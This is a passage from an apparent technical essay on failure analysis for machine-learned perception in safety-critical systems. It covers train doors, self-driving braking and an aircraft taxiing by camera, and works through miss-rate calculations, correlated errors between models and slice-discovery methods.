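| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90 percent of flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak with three trees, and either too weak or too strong in a wind of 9 metres per second. They listed these errors under "stopped too soon, applied too long", although that category usually concerns how long a command lasts.

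They concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resembled those in training. The evidence for this is thin. They flew the drone 20 times in each scenario whose flight paths they show. If the 95 percent success rate also comes from 20 flights, one flight failed, and the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in five. Even without wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum. The paper lists this as a hazard, but they still counted the flights as successes.

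The paper lists slow motors and noisy sensors among the disturbances, but it reports results only for wind and different obstacles, so the assumption that the motors respond promptly is untested. Senczyszyn and colleagues planned to retrain the drone with stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report the outcome. The case study does provide a way to connect a failed flight to a type of unsafe action and then to a change in training. It doesn't show how much STPA contributed, because an engineer could also have found the effect of wind by varying it in the simulator.

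### When actions change later inputs

An FMEA usually traces one wrong prediction at a time, as if the next input would be the same whatever the system did. In a closed loop, the system's actions change what its sensors receive next. Suppose the camera model misses a passenger and the door starts to close. The door covers part of the passenger in the image, so the model is more likely to miss them in the next frame too. A test on images of open doors would not reveal this. The analyst has to trace how the action changes the next camera image.

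Feedback can also take months. The slides give the example of predictive policing, where a model uses crime records to decide where to send officers. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and police record 60 in the district they patrol heavily and 30 in the other. A model trained on these records would estimate twice as much crime in the first district and send more officers there, which would produce more records. The assumption that recorded crime reflects actual crime becomes less true the more the police rely on the model.

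The train door could change people's behaviour in a similar way. Once passengers learn that it reopens on contact, some may put an arm in the gap to catch the train. The railway may have tested the door with people who tried to avoid it, but now more passengers might touch it on purpose.

### Monitoring assumptions in operation

Because assumptions can stop being true, the Machine Learning in Production slides recommend monitoring them and adjusting the specification when they change. How well this works depends on what the system can measure. In an example from Schubert and colleagues, an automated vehicle approaches a pedestrian on a crossing. Safety engineers would like to monitor the probability that the vehicle fails to detect the pedestrian, but the vehicle cannot measure this directly while driving. It can use substitutes, such as the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, or the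 weather, time of day and speed, which all affect detection.

Other problems are easier to observe. A separate computer can expect a regular signal from the one that runs the model and react if the signal stops. The vehicle can also measure overheating, and checks can flag glare or a dirty lens. At the train door, a monitor could cover some of the assumptions in part:

| Assumption | What a monitor can observe | What it can miss |
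|---|---|---|
| The motor reverses in time | Delay between "open" and the first movement | Whether the motor could push back a crowd |
| The pressure sensor works | Its response to a test before the first train | A thin strap |
| The light is good enough | Brightness of the image | A dark coat against a dark door |
| The operator is watching | Time taken to answer a test prompt | Whether the operator would understand a real alarm |
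| The model has missed nobody | The model's uncertainty | A passenger the model misses with high confidence |

The last row is the hardest because a monitor that uses the same image may have the same blind spot as the model.

A monitor also needs a threshold and a response. Schubert and colleagues leave thresholds out of their process, so a railway that followed it would know the camera's temperature but would still have to decide when to take the train out of service. The response may depend on people. In Warsaw, the tower gave the crew delayed wind data that implied a slight headwind, while the crew's display showed a tailwind above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots. The crew talked about the change in the wind but did not act on it, and touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots.

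## Can the path from error to hazard be calculated?

For some systems, engineers can calculate how many wrong predictions it takes to cause a crash. They need numbers for everything between the model and the harm, such as speeds, distances and delays. A car stopping for an obstacle is a convenient example because most of the calculation is school physics.

Suppose the car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. The brakes take half a second to respond, and the car travels another 10 metres in that time, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the model can detect an obstacle from 70 metres away, the car has 20 metres to spare, which it covers in one second.

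The model processes ten frames a second, the first 0.1 seconds after the obstacle comes into range, so it has ten chances to detect the obstacle in time. If it first detects the obstacle in the tenth frame, the car stops with its bumper just touching the obstacle. If it misses the obstacle in all ten frames, the car collides with it.

| Frames missed in a row | Detection after | Distance left when the brakes engage | Impact speed |
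|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0 s | 40 m | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 s | 38 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 14 | 1.5 s | 30 m | 10 m/s |
| 19 | 2.0 s | 20 m | 14 m/s |

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) gives a general formula for the number of chances, k = ⌊rf/v⌋, where r is the spare distance, f is the number of frames per second, v is the speed, and the brackets mean rounding down. For our car, k is 20 × 10 / 20 = 10. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the braking distance grows to 50 metres, which reduces the spare distance, and k falls to 5. At 25 metres per second on a dry road, the car would need 75 metres to stop, and even a model that never missed anything would detect the obstacle too late.

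The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still on a straight road and that the car, once it starts braking, keeps braking until it stops. It also assumes that false alarms are harmless. At worst, they would make the car keep stopping unnecessarily, which Vaicenavicius and co-authors call "functionally useless, but never unsafe". This is true in their scenario because no other car follows close behind.

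### One miss rate, four different risks

If the model misses the obstacle in 10 percent of frames, and misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But successive frames show the same obstacle in the same light a tenth of a second apart, so whatever caused one miss may well cause another. The average miss rate is 10 percent in all four rows of this invented example.

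| How the misses occur | Probability of ten in a row |
|---|---|
| Independently in every frame | 1 in 10 billion |
| In 5 percent of frames by day and 55 percent at night, with a tenth of the obstacles at night | 1 in 4,000 |
| In runs, with a 70 percent chance that another miss follows each miss | 1 in 250 |
| In every frame for 1 percent of obstacles, and in about 9 percent of frames for the rest | 1 in 100 |

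Engineers cannot distinguish these cases from the average miss rate alone. They need recordings of whole approaches so that they can count consecutive misses.

The type of dependence also determines which remedies work. On the wet road, the model has only five chances to detect the obstacle. If misses are independent, the probability that it misses every time rises from one in ten billion to one in 100,000. In the last row, the probability stays at about one in 100. Better brakes or a faster camera would hardly help with obstacles that the model never detects.

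To calculate the number of collisions, Vaicenavicius and colleagues multiply the probability by the number of obstacles the car meets. If it meets one every 1,000 kilometres, the independent misses lead to one collision in ten trillion kilometres, and the misses in the last row lead to one in 100,000 kilometres. The paper's rule is to make pessimistic assumptions about anything the data cannot settle. If the tests cannot rule out that the model always misses 1 percent of obstacles, an engineer arguing that the car is safe has to use the last row. To show that the car is unsafe, the engineer should make optimistic assumptions instead.

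Fault trees have a similar difficulty, because the usual calculation treats their basic events as independent. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more flexible diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each node has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. In the paper's example, a car has two different sensors. Dense traffic impairs one directly and the other indirectly, because vehicles hide each other. A fault tree would list dense traffic and hidden vehicles as separate, independent events, but the network can connect them.

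The network can also help engineers avoid choosing the wrong remedy. In another example from the paper, the model misses fewer objects in bright images, but the weather affects both the brightness and the misses, and brightness by itself makes detection worse. An engineer who brightened every image because of this correlation would raise the miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 percent. Adjusting images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the reliability of a real network would depend on how well the experts chose its arrows.

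### From the crash back to the detector

The car in our example needed only one detection. A real car may miss the obstacle again in later frames and stop braking, so the analyst has to consider misses scattered over the whole approach. An approach of 150 frames, each a detection or a miss, has 2¹⁵⁰ possible sequences, which is too many to trace forward one at a time.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima work backward from the crash instead. STEAM, the first half of their paper, defines an error sequence as a component's errors over time. The sequence is hazardous if it makes the vehicle behave hazardously. A hazardous error pattern describes a set of such sequences, for example "at least 19 misses in 150 frames".

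MoSAFE, the second half, derives these patterns. For each component, it works out the weakest precondition of a dangerous output, which is the least restrictive description of the inputs that would produce it. A stricter description would leave out some dangerous inputs. In the paper's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second should brake gently for 15 seconds and stop 5 metres behind a stationary vehicle.

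1. The analysts start with the vehicle and ask how much braking it can lose. They assume that it accelerates during an interruption and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared afterwards. A crash then requires interruptions that add up to at least 1.97 seconds, or 19 steps of a tenth of a second.
2. The driving software interrupts the braking whenever the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, reports no vehicle ahead. A crash therefore requires 19 such reports.
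3. The tracker bridges short gaps in the detections, so an exact description of the dangerous inputs would be complicated. But it never adds misses of its own, so the detector must have missed the vehicle at least 19 times.
4. The detector is a neural network, and the derivation stops there. Engineers run tests to estimate how often the pattern occurs.

The pattern is conservative because it includes many harmless sequences. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second in one of the paper's examples, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment does the same. MoSAFE uses the worst case for every total. It can also grade the harm. An impact in the most severe injury class, above 10.3 metres per second, requires the car to lose more than 3.57 seconds of braking.

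Although the derivation runs backward, its result belongs in the forward table. Fewer than 19 misses are harmless in this scenario, so the analyst can replace the vague row "vehicle missed" with "vehicle missed in at least 19 of 150 frames" and give it a severity based on the impact speed.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on real driving software in a detailed simulator. With values adjusted to that software, their model predicted that up to 16 misses in a row would be safe. They then simulated 23 to 27 misses at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each number. The car never crashed with 23 misses, crashed in 17 percent of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27. The prediction was too cautious mainly because the model assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can whenever it isn't braking.

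In their safety argument, they use the higher figure and treat 24 misses within 56 frames as the danger threshold. I would be more comfortable with the lower figure, because a hundred runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 3 percent, and the simulator may not include everything that makes a real car accelerate.

The method also requires an interpretable interface between the components. If one large neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, there may be no point inside it where an engineer can see that it has missed a vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say their reasoning does not apply to systems that consist mainly of neural networks.

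### From missed frames to a crash rate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *The missing link* provides a template for the part that connects a perception model's test results with the safety of the whole car. For each dangerous scenario, it splits the probability of a crash into three factors:

P(crash) = P(crash | pattern and scenario) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(scenario)

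The vertical bar means "given". The last factor is how often the scenario arises, the middle one is how often the model then produces the hazardous pattern of errors, and the first is how often that pattern ends in a crash. Only the middle factor depends directly on the model, so engineers can keep most of the argument when they retrain the model.

The case study uses a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The hazardous pattern is at least 14 misses, as in the earlier example with the tracker, and the approach lasts at most 55 frames. If p is the miss rate per frame and the misses are independent, the probability of the pattern is

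∑ C(55, m) pᵐ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵐ, for m from 14 to 55,

where m is the number of misses and C(55, m) is the number of ways to distribute them over 55 frames. The template also separates conditions that affect perception, for which it suggests the checklist of visual hazards from CV-HAZOP. The case study distinguishes only crowded scenes from all others.

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
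| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit for the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper limit for the pattern | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

The two limits, weighted by their shares, add up to about one in 10,000. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of this, although the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in them. Their limit is high because only 67 test frames were crowded. If engineers confirmed the measured miss rate of 4.5 percent with much more data, the limit for the pattern would fall to about one in ten million. The sensible next step would be to collect more crowded scenes before changing the detector.

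For the other two factors, the case study assumes that every such pattern ends in a crash and that there is a stopped vehicle at every intersection, with an intersection every 500 metres. The final limit is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so this limit allows up to one crash every 5,000 kilometres. The true rate could be much lower, since both assumptions are pessimistic.

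However, it is optimistic to assume that misses are independent. *The missing link* acknowledges that this assumption fails for unusual-looking cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one in 1,000 stopped cars were like that, the probability of the pattern would be at least one in 1,000, ten times the limit the case study calculated for all scenes together.

### Errors that traffic makes harmless

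A car can overlook another vehicle without having an accident if nothing dangerous is happening at the time. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), from City, University of London and Intel, includes this in a model of motorway driving. The paper uses "hazard" for a dangerous traffic situation, so a hazard can exist before the car makes any mistake. The simulated car moves at random between five states: no hazard, a hazard recognised, a hazard overlooked, a hazard recognised late, and a reaction to a hazard that doesn't exist. Every state except "no hazard" can lead to an accident, which ends the run.

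The researchers took the frequency of hazards from drone recordings of German motorways. They counted a situation as hazardous if vehicles could collide within five seconds, assuming the one in front braked and the one behind accelerated. A new hazard arose on average about 18 seconds after the previous one ended, and lasted about four seconds.

Over 9,100 hours of driving, roughly a million kilometres, this adds up to about 1.5 million hazards. A car that overlooks one in 10,000 would miss about 150. The researchers had no data on how often an overlooked hazard leads to an accident, so they tried several values, most of them around one in 10,000. The probability of at least one accident was then almost 2 percent, and it rose to 8 percent when the car overlooked five hazards in 10,000. The acceptable rate of perception failures can therefore be much higher than the acceptable rate of accidents.

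The car's reaction mattered more than its perception. If a hazard that the car recognised at once still had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident, the probability of an accident over the 9,100 hours rose above 80 percent. This is because the car recognises nearly all of the 1.5 million hazards, and the small chance of a bad reaction applies to each of them.

One of the paper's results contradicts the braking example, in which nine missed frames do no harm and nineteen lead to an impact at 14 metres per second. Popov and co-authors varied the average time the car overlooks a hazard from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds and found no visible effect on safety. They conclude that engineers don't need to estimate this duration very precisely. But their model gives an overlooked hazard the same chance of causing an accident however long the car overlooks it, so the duration could hardly have made a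 difference.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

All these calculations are harder in a closed loop, where the system's actions change the next image. One solution is to simulate the loop with an error model in place of the camera and the network. The error model takes the true position of each object and adds missed detections and position errors at the rates that engineers measured in tests. Because the simulator does not draw images, it can run thousands of journeys quickly.

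A simulation like this is only as accurate as its error model. If engineers fit the error model only to the average miss rate, it will generate independent misses, as in the first row of the table of four risks. To generate the consecutive misses in the third row, they have to make each miss depend on the previous frame. Very rare accidents are also hard to find by simulation, because a one-in-ten-billion event might not appear in a billion runs.

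A Markov chain models a system as a list of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. A computer can use it to calculate the probability of reaching a dangerous state without repeated runs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line using a camera image, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

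The researchers divided each quantity into a few ranges and replaced the camera and the network with a confusion matrix. The matrix for heading comes from 11,108 test images, and its three ranges are numbered 0, 1 and 2.

| True heading | Estimated 0 | Estimated 1 | Estimated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

They write α(s, s′) for the probability that the network estimates s′ when the true state is s, and calculate it by dividing each entry by its row total. For example, α(2, 0) is 744/1,972, or 0.377. At each step, the Markov chain draws an estimate with these probabilities, the controller selects a command based on the estimate, and a simple model of the aircraft determines the next true state. A program then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35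 degrees away from it.

The method doesn't require access to the network's internals, and developers usually have a confusion matrix already. But it assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions in use stay the same. The chain also treats each error as independent of earlier ones. Suppose the aircraft would leave the taxiway if the network misjudged heading 2 five times in a row. The network gets this heading wrong in 48.4 percent of images, so the chain would give a probability of 0.484⁵, or 2.7 percent. If a low sun caused the error and persisted for all five images, the probability could be as high as 48.4 percent.

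The matrix contains a zero because the network never mistook heading 1 for heading 2 in 2,101 images. In a chain with these probabilities, that mistake is impossible, although its true rate could be as high as one in 700. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also use the number of images to calculate a confidence interval for the final result.

They add a check that accepts or rejects each image before the system uses the network's estimate. The check accepted 82.1 percent of the test images. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it stops after a set number of rejections in a row. The chain again assumes that attempts are independent, which puts the probability of two rejections in a row at 3.2 percent. But an image taken a moment later in the same glare would probably fail too, so the aircraft might stop more often than calculated.

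*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark groups and makes a confusion matrix for each, so the analysis can keep the lighting constant as the aircraft moves. For comparison, it also analyses the pooled data, which in effect assumes that the light can change at random from one step to the next. Splitting the data captures the kind of dependence in the day-and-night row of the earlier table. However, the analysis still treats errors within each group as independent, so an unusual marking that the network misreads every time would need its own group.

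### Which sequences of predictions are safe?

Engineers can also leave the network out of the calculation and work out what it would have to do. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes how to automatically derive the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the whole system safe. For our braking car, this would be that the network detects an obstacle at least once in the first ten frames after it comes into range. A stronger assumption would rule out networks that are safe in this car.

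The computer starts with a diagram of all the states of the controller and the aircraft, and the steps between them. Engineers first check that the system would be safe if every estimate were correct, since otherwise the fault is not in the network's estimates. The computer then marks the unsafe states and works backward to mark every state from which the network could no longer prevent an unsafe one. The sequences of estimates that avoid all marked states make up the assumption. Păsăreanu and co-authors prove that the system is safe with a given network if and only if the network satisfies this assumption.

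The calculation uses no miss rates, so it does not depend on whether errors are independent. But someone still has to show that the network satisfies the assumption, and proving this for every possible image is infeasible. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest a monitor that would intervene when the network's outputs violate the assumption.

Such a monitor often lacks access to the true state. On an empty road, ten correct reports of "nothing there" in a row look exactly like ten misses, so a monitor that received only the detector's output would have to stop the car on every empty road. The paper suggests getting the true state from another sensor where possible. Otherwise, the computer can derive a stricter assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. Engineers can then use test data to estimate how often the monitor would intervene, and so judge whether the system would still be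 useful.

### Training on the errors that matter

Once engineers can calculate the effect of an error, they can use the result to train the model. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso et al., 2022) proposes doing this with a risk function, which takes the true situation and a perception error and gives the resulting risk to the whole system. During training, riskier errors receive a larger penalty, and the developers generate more training data for situations where errors are most dangerous. In a simulated task where an aircraft had to detect and avoid others, this method reduced the risk of collision by 37 percent compared with a baseline system.

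The braking example shows how much the risk of the same error can vary. Assume again that the model misses 10 percent of frames independently, and take the probability of a collision as the risk. If the model misses the obstacle in the first frame, at 68 metres, it has nine more chances to detect it, and the risk is one in a billion. A miss in the ninth frame, at 52 metres, leaves one more chance, so the risk is one in ten. A miss in the tenth, at 50 metres, makes the collision certain. Training with these risks would concentrate almost entirely on obstacles between 50 and 60 metres away.

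If the model never detects 1 percent of obstacles, those obstacles account for a tenth of all misses in the first frame. A miss at 68 metres then leads to a collision one time in ten, instead of the one time in a billion expected if errors were independent. A developer who had assumed independence would have given those early misses almost no weight in training.

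## Why are neural networks harder to analyse than other components?

When engineers analyse a hydraulic brake, they know what each part is for, how it can fail and roughly how often it does. They lack much of this knowledge for a neural network. The calculations for the braking car used a measured miss rate instead, which worked badly when there were obstacles the model never detected.

### No complete specification

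Engineers can fully specify the train door's pressure sensor by stating how much force must trigger it and how quickly. They can't do this for the camera model, because nobody can write down exactly which images show a person. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that the car safety standard assumes each component has a full specification that engineers can check it against. A model instead has training examples, which cover only some of the inputs it may receive. More examples would help, but some tasks may be "inherently unspecifiable", because rules only partly capture a human category such as "pedestrian".

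People can disagree about whether a neural network's output is wrong, which affects the first column of an FMEA. For example, if someone on the platform leans into the train to say goodbye, two people labelling the test images may disagree about whether there is a person in the doorway. The answer "nobody" would then be an error according to only one of them.

A partial specification can still provide a useful check. Salay and co-authors suggest the rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall. At the train door, this rule could discard a giant figure on an advertisement. It wouldn't help with a passenger the model missed, because there would be no detection to check.

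Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, doesn't try to define the right output for every input either. He uses a safety contract, which states what the system must guarantee when certain assumptions are true:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every input i

A(i) means that input i satisfies the assumptions, M(i) is the output, and G is the guarantee. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" would be too vague a guarantee, because G must specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or how well hidden the person may be, and how many consecutive errors the system may make.

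For the train door, the assumptions might be a clean lens and a well-lit doorway. The guarantee might be that the model reports anyone taller than 80 cm in at least one of any five consecutive images. The analyst can then write "person missed in five consecutive images" in the table, and a tester can look for that error. The guarantee would not cover a crawling baby, so someone has to decide how else to protect the baby.

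### No parts with functions of their own

An engineer can divide a brake into pads, discs and hydraulic lines and ask how each could fail. A neural network has layers, but developers don't assign each layer a function, such as detecting heads or coats. Researchers can sometimes work out what a region of a trained network does. However, Salay and colleagues warn that this structure emerges during training and can change arbitrarily if developers retrain the network on slightly different data. Retraining could therefore make an FMEA of the layers out of date.

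Neural networks are hardest to analyse in end-to-end designs, where a single network steers the car directly from camera images. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard should not encourage these designs. If ordinary programs connect several smaller models, the analyst can at least trace each model's output to the next component.

The paper also argues that machine-learned components do not fail in new ways. A fault may be specific to machine learning, such as a poorly chosen training set, but like most software faults, it can only cause "an incorrect output for some input". Existing methods of failure analysis should therefore apply.

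This is convincing for the consequences, which are the same whether a network or a programmer's mistake produced the false "nobody". But "for some input" leaves open when the errors occur. Suppose a bug makes the door software ignore the camera for one second after midnight. An engineer who finds the faulty line knows which inputs it affects, can estimate how often they arise, and can correct the line. A network's answer may depend on millions of numbers, with no single faulty line to find. Ordinary bugs are also unknown until somebody finds them, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that the occurrence score in an FMEA has no reliable basis.

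### Errors that gather in groups

Basing that score on the model's accuracy is misleading for the detector in *Planning for Mistakes* that always misses wheelchair users. Suppose one passenger in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, and compare this detector with an equally accurate one whose misses are random.

| | Random misses | Only wheelchair users missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Misses per million passengers | 100 | 100 |
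| Chance of missing a given wheelchair user | 1 in 10,000 | Certain |
| Chance that a test with 10,000 random passengers finds no misses | 37% | 37% |
| Misses per million at a hospital stop, where 1 passenger in 100 uses a wheelchair | 100 | 10,000 |

A wheelchair user who passes through a train door twice a day would expect one random miss in about 14 years. With the second detector, this passenger depends on the pressure sensor twice a day. If the sensor fails once in 1,000 closings, the door will trap the passenger about every 16 months, instead of once in nearly 14,000 years.

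Such groups often arise because a model has learned a shortcut. *Planning for Mistakes* mentions models that mistake dogs in snow for wolves because they rely on the background. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a more dangerous shortcut in models that look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The models learned to rely on the chest drains that doctors use to treat collapsed lungs, so they often made mistakes when there was no drain. Missing a collapsed lung in such a patient could be life-threatening.

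A larger test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Burton notes that the share of failed tests estimates the failure rate in use only if the test inputs reflect how often each situation occurs, and nobody knows this exactly for a complex environment. Engineers who deliberately collect difficult images over-represent them in the test. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, consider test data good if it exposes defects, so the measured performance should at first fall. A test with 9,000 ordinary passengers and 1,000 wheelchair users would give the second detector an accuracy of 90 percent. This figure is no better than 99.99 percent as an estimate of daily misses, but the test would reveal that wheelchair users are at risk.

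The most useful response is to measure the miss rate for each group separately, then weight it by how often the group occurs and how severe a miss would be. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) takes a step in this direction by evaluating 44 networks with separate error categories and with metrics for the pedestrians most at risk, such as someone standing directly in front of the car. Measuring by group works as long as the engineers know which groups to measure.

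### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model may detect a passenger that the first misses. Salay and colleagues recommend redundant pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement reveals a possible error. Suppose each of two models misses one passenger in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both models would miss the same passenger once in a million. If they shared a tenth of their misses, this would happen once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

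The best-known evidence that such sharing occurs comes from ordinary software. In 1978, researchers proposed having several teams write the same program separately and combining their outputs by vote, hoping the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs.

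Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent.

The common failures involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed the mistakes on a lack of understanding of the mathematics, not on the specification. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than a calculation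 based on independence would predict, not that it never works, and warned that other programs might behave differently. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Again, failures coincided more often than expected, even between programs in different languages. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

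In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong.

| Measurement | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which at least two of 27 student programs failed | 127 | 1,255 |
| Inputs on which at least two of 48 AI-written programs failed | 115 | 429 |
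| Same wrong answer when two models are wrong (71 models) | 33% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer when two models are wrong (349 models) | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. A railway that bought the two best models on the market might therefore get less protection than it expected. However, the percentages don't show how often both models are wrong at once. The chance figures also assume that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers, which is rarely true of exam questions. The models answered text questions, so camera models might share more or fewer errors.

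Redundancy can still be worthwhile. Ron and co-authors formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and let each group vote, which corrected mistakes that only one member made but not those that two members shared. The groups failed on an average of 131 inputs in a million, compared with 387 for single programs. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single programs' failures, and without it their average would have been about 173. While 68 percent of the groups never failed, the others failed on about 416 inputs each.

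A second model therefore belongs in an FMEA as a safeguard only if engineers have measured how often both models fail together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when a system has to be extremely reliable. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence would predict a joint failure once in ten billion hours. To check that rate, engineers would have to run the programs for more than a million years. The pressure sensor is a more convincing safeguard for the camera model than a second camera model, because it doesn't depend on light.

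### New surroundings, attacks and retraining

A model's miss rate can rise even when nothing inside the model has changed, whereas a steel axle weakens with age and engineers can inspect it for cracks. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train whose model detects adults accurately but fails to detect children or unicyclists because there were none in the training data. If the railway begins to allow bicycles on board in May, a miss rate measured in April may no longer be valid. An analyst can prepare for this by listing the conditions that the tests covered and testing again if any of them change.

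An attacker can make errors far more frequent than they were in testing. If the model always mistakes a certain sticker for an obstacle, someone could put one on the platform to stop the train from leaving. The table already lists this consequence under phantom obstacles, but an occurrence score means little if an attacker decides when the error happens. An attacker may also choose the error with the worst consequences. For deliberate attacks, it is safer to rank the rows by severity and by how easy the error is to cause.

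Engineers usually retrain a network to reduce its errors. Salay and colleagues note that retraining can produce a structurally different network, even from the same training data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. In an invented example, the old model misses 100 passengers in a million and the new one misses 80. The new model looks safer, but 60 of its misses are people with umbrellas, whom the old model detected. Finding this problem requires comparing the two models image by image, because it doesn't show in the totals.

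After retraining, the columns that trace a "nobody" prediction to a closing door remain valid if the rest of the train is unchanged. The occurrence scores, the causes and any alarm threshold that engineers adjusted to the old model need new evidence.

### Searching the data for failing groups

Engineers might never think of measuring the miss rate for people with umbrellas. Slice discovery is an automatic search for groups of inputs, called slices, on which a model performs badly. Domino does this in three steps:

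1. A separate network converts each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. It does the same for text, which makes images and descriptions comparable.
2. A clustering program groups images that are similar in content and also in the kind of mistake the model makes.
3. The program looks for the words that best match each group, for example "person in a wheelchair".

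To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 tasks in which a model performed badly on a known group. Some groups were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and others involved a misleading connection that the model could learn, like the one between collapsed lungs and chest drains. Domino found the group in 36 percent of the tasks, while earlier methods found it in at most 23 percent. It gave the group exactly the right name in 35 percent of the tasks. Because Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the groups, an engineer shouldn't take an empty result as evidence that a model has no weak groups.

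Finding a group is useful only if people interpret it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images and asked them to describe where a model failed. Some sets came from Domino or a similar program, PlaneSpot, and others were random collections of the model's mistakes. The researchers then tested each description on a new sample of matching images and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object.

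| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant. The percentages cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the researchers couldn't find enough matching images for the rest.

Even when the pattern was clear, with at least 15 of the 20 images fitting a student's description, the description was correct only 60 percent of the time, about the same as for all the Domino and PlaneSpot sets. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs select the failures within a group and leave out the successes. If a model misses 10 percent of all passengers and 10 percent of those with umbrellas, a program could still collect 20 missed passengers with umbrellas, and anyone who saw them would blame the umbrellas. Three students looked at each set, and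 all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot sets.

Newer methods address some of these weaknesses. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes methods that group images before describing the groups, like Domino, from methods that tag each image with visible features and then search for combinations of tags with many errors. The second approach produces groups that are easier to understand. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) limits the search to features that describe the system's intended operating conditions, so safety engineers can use the results directly. The method is designed to compensate for errors in its automatic labels, but it cannot identify wheelchair users as a group unless the predefined list of features includes wheelchairs.

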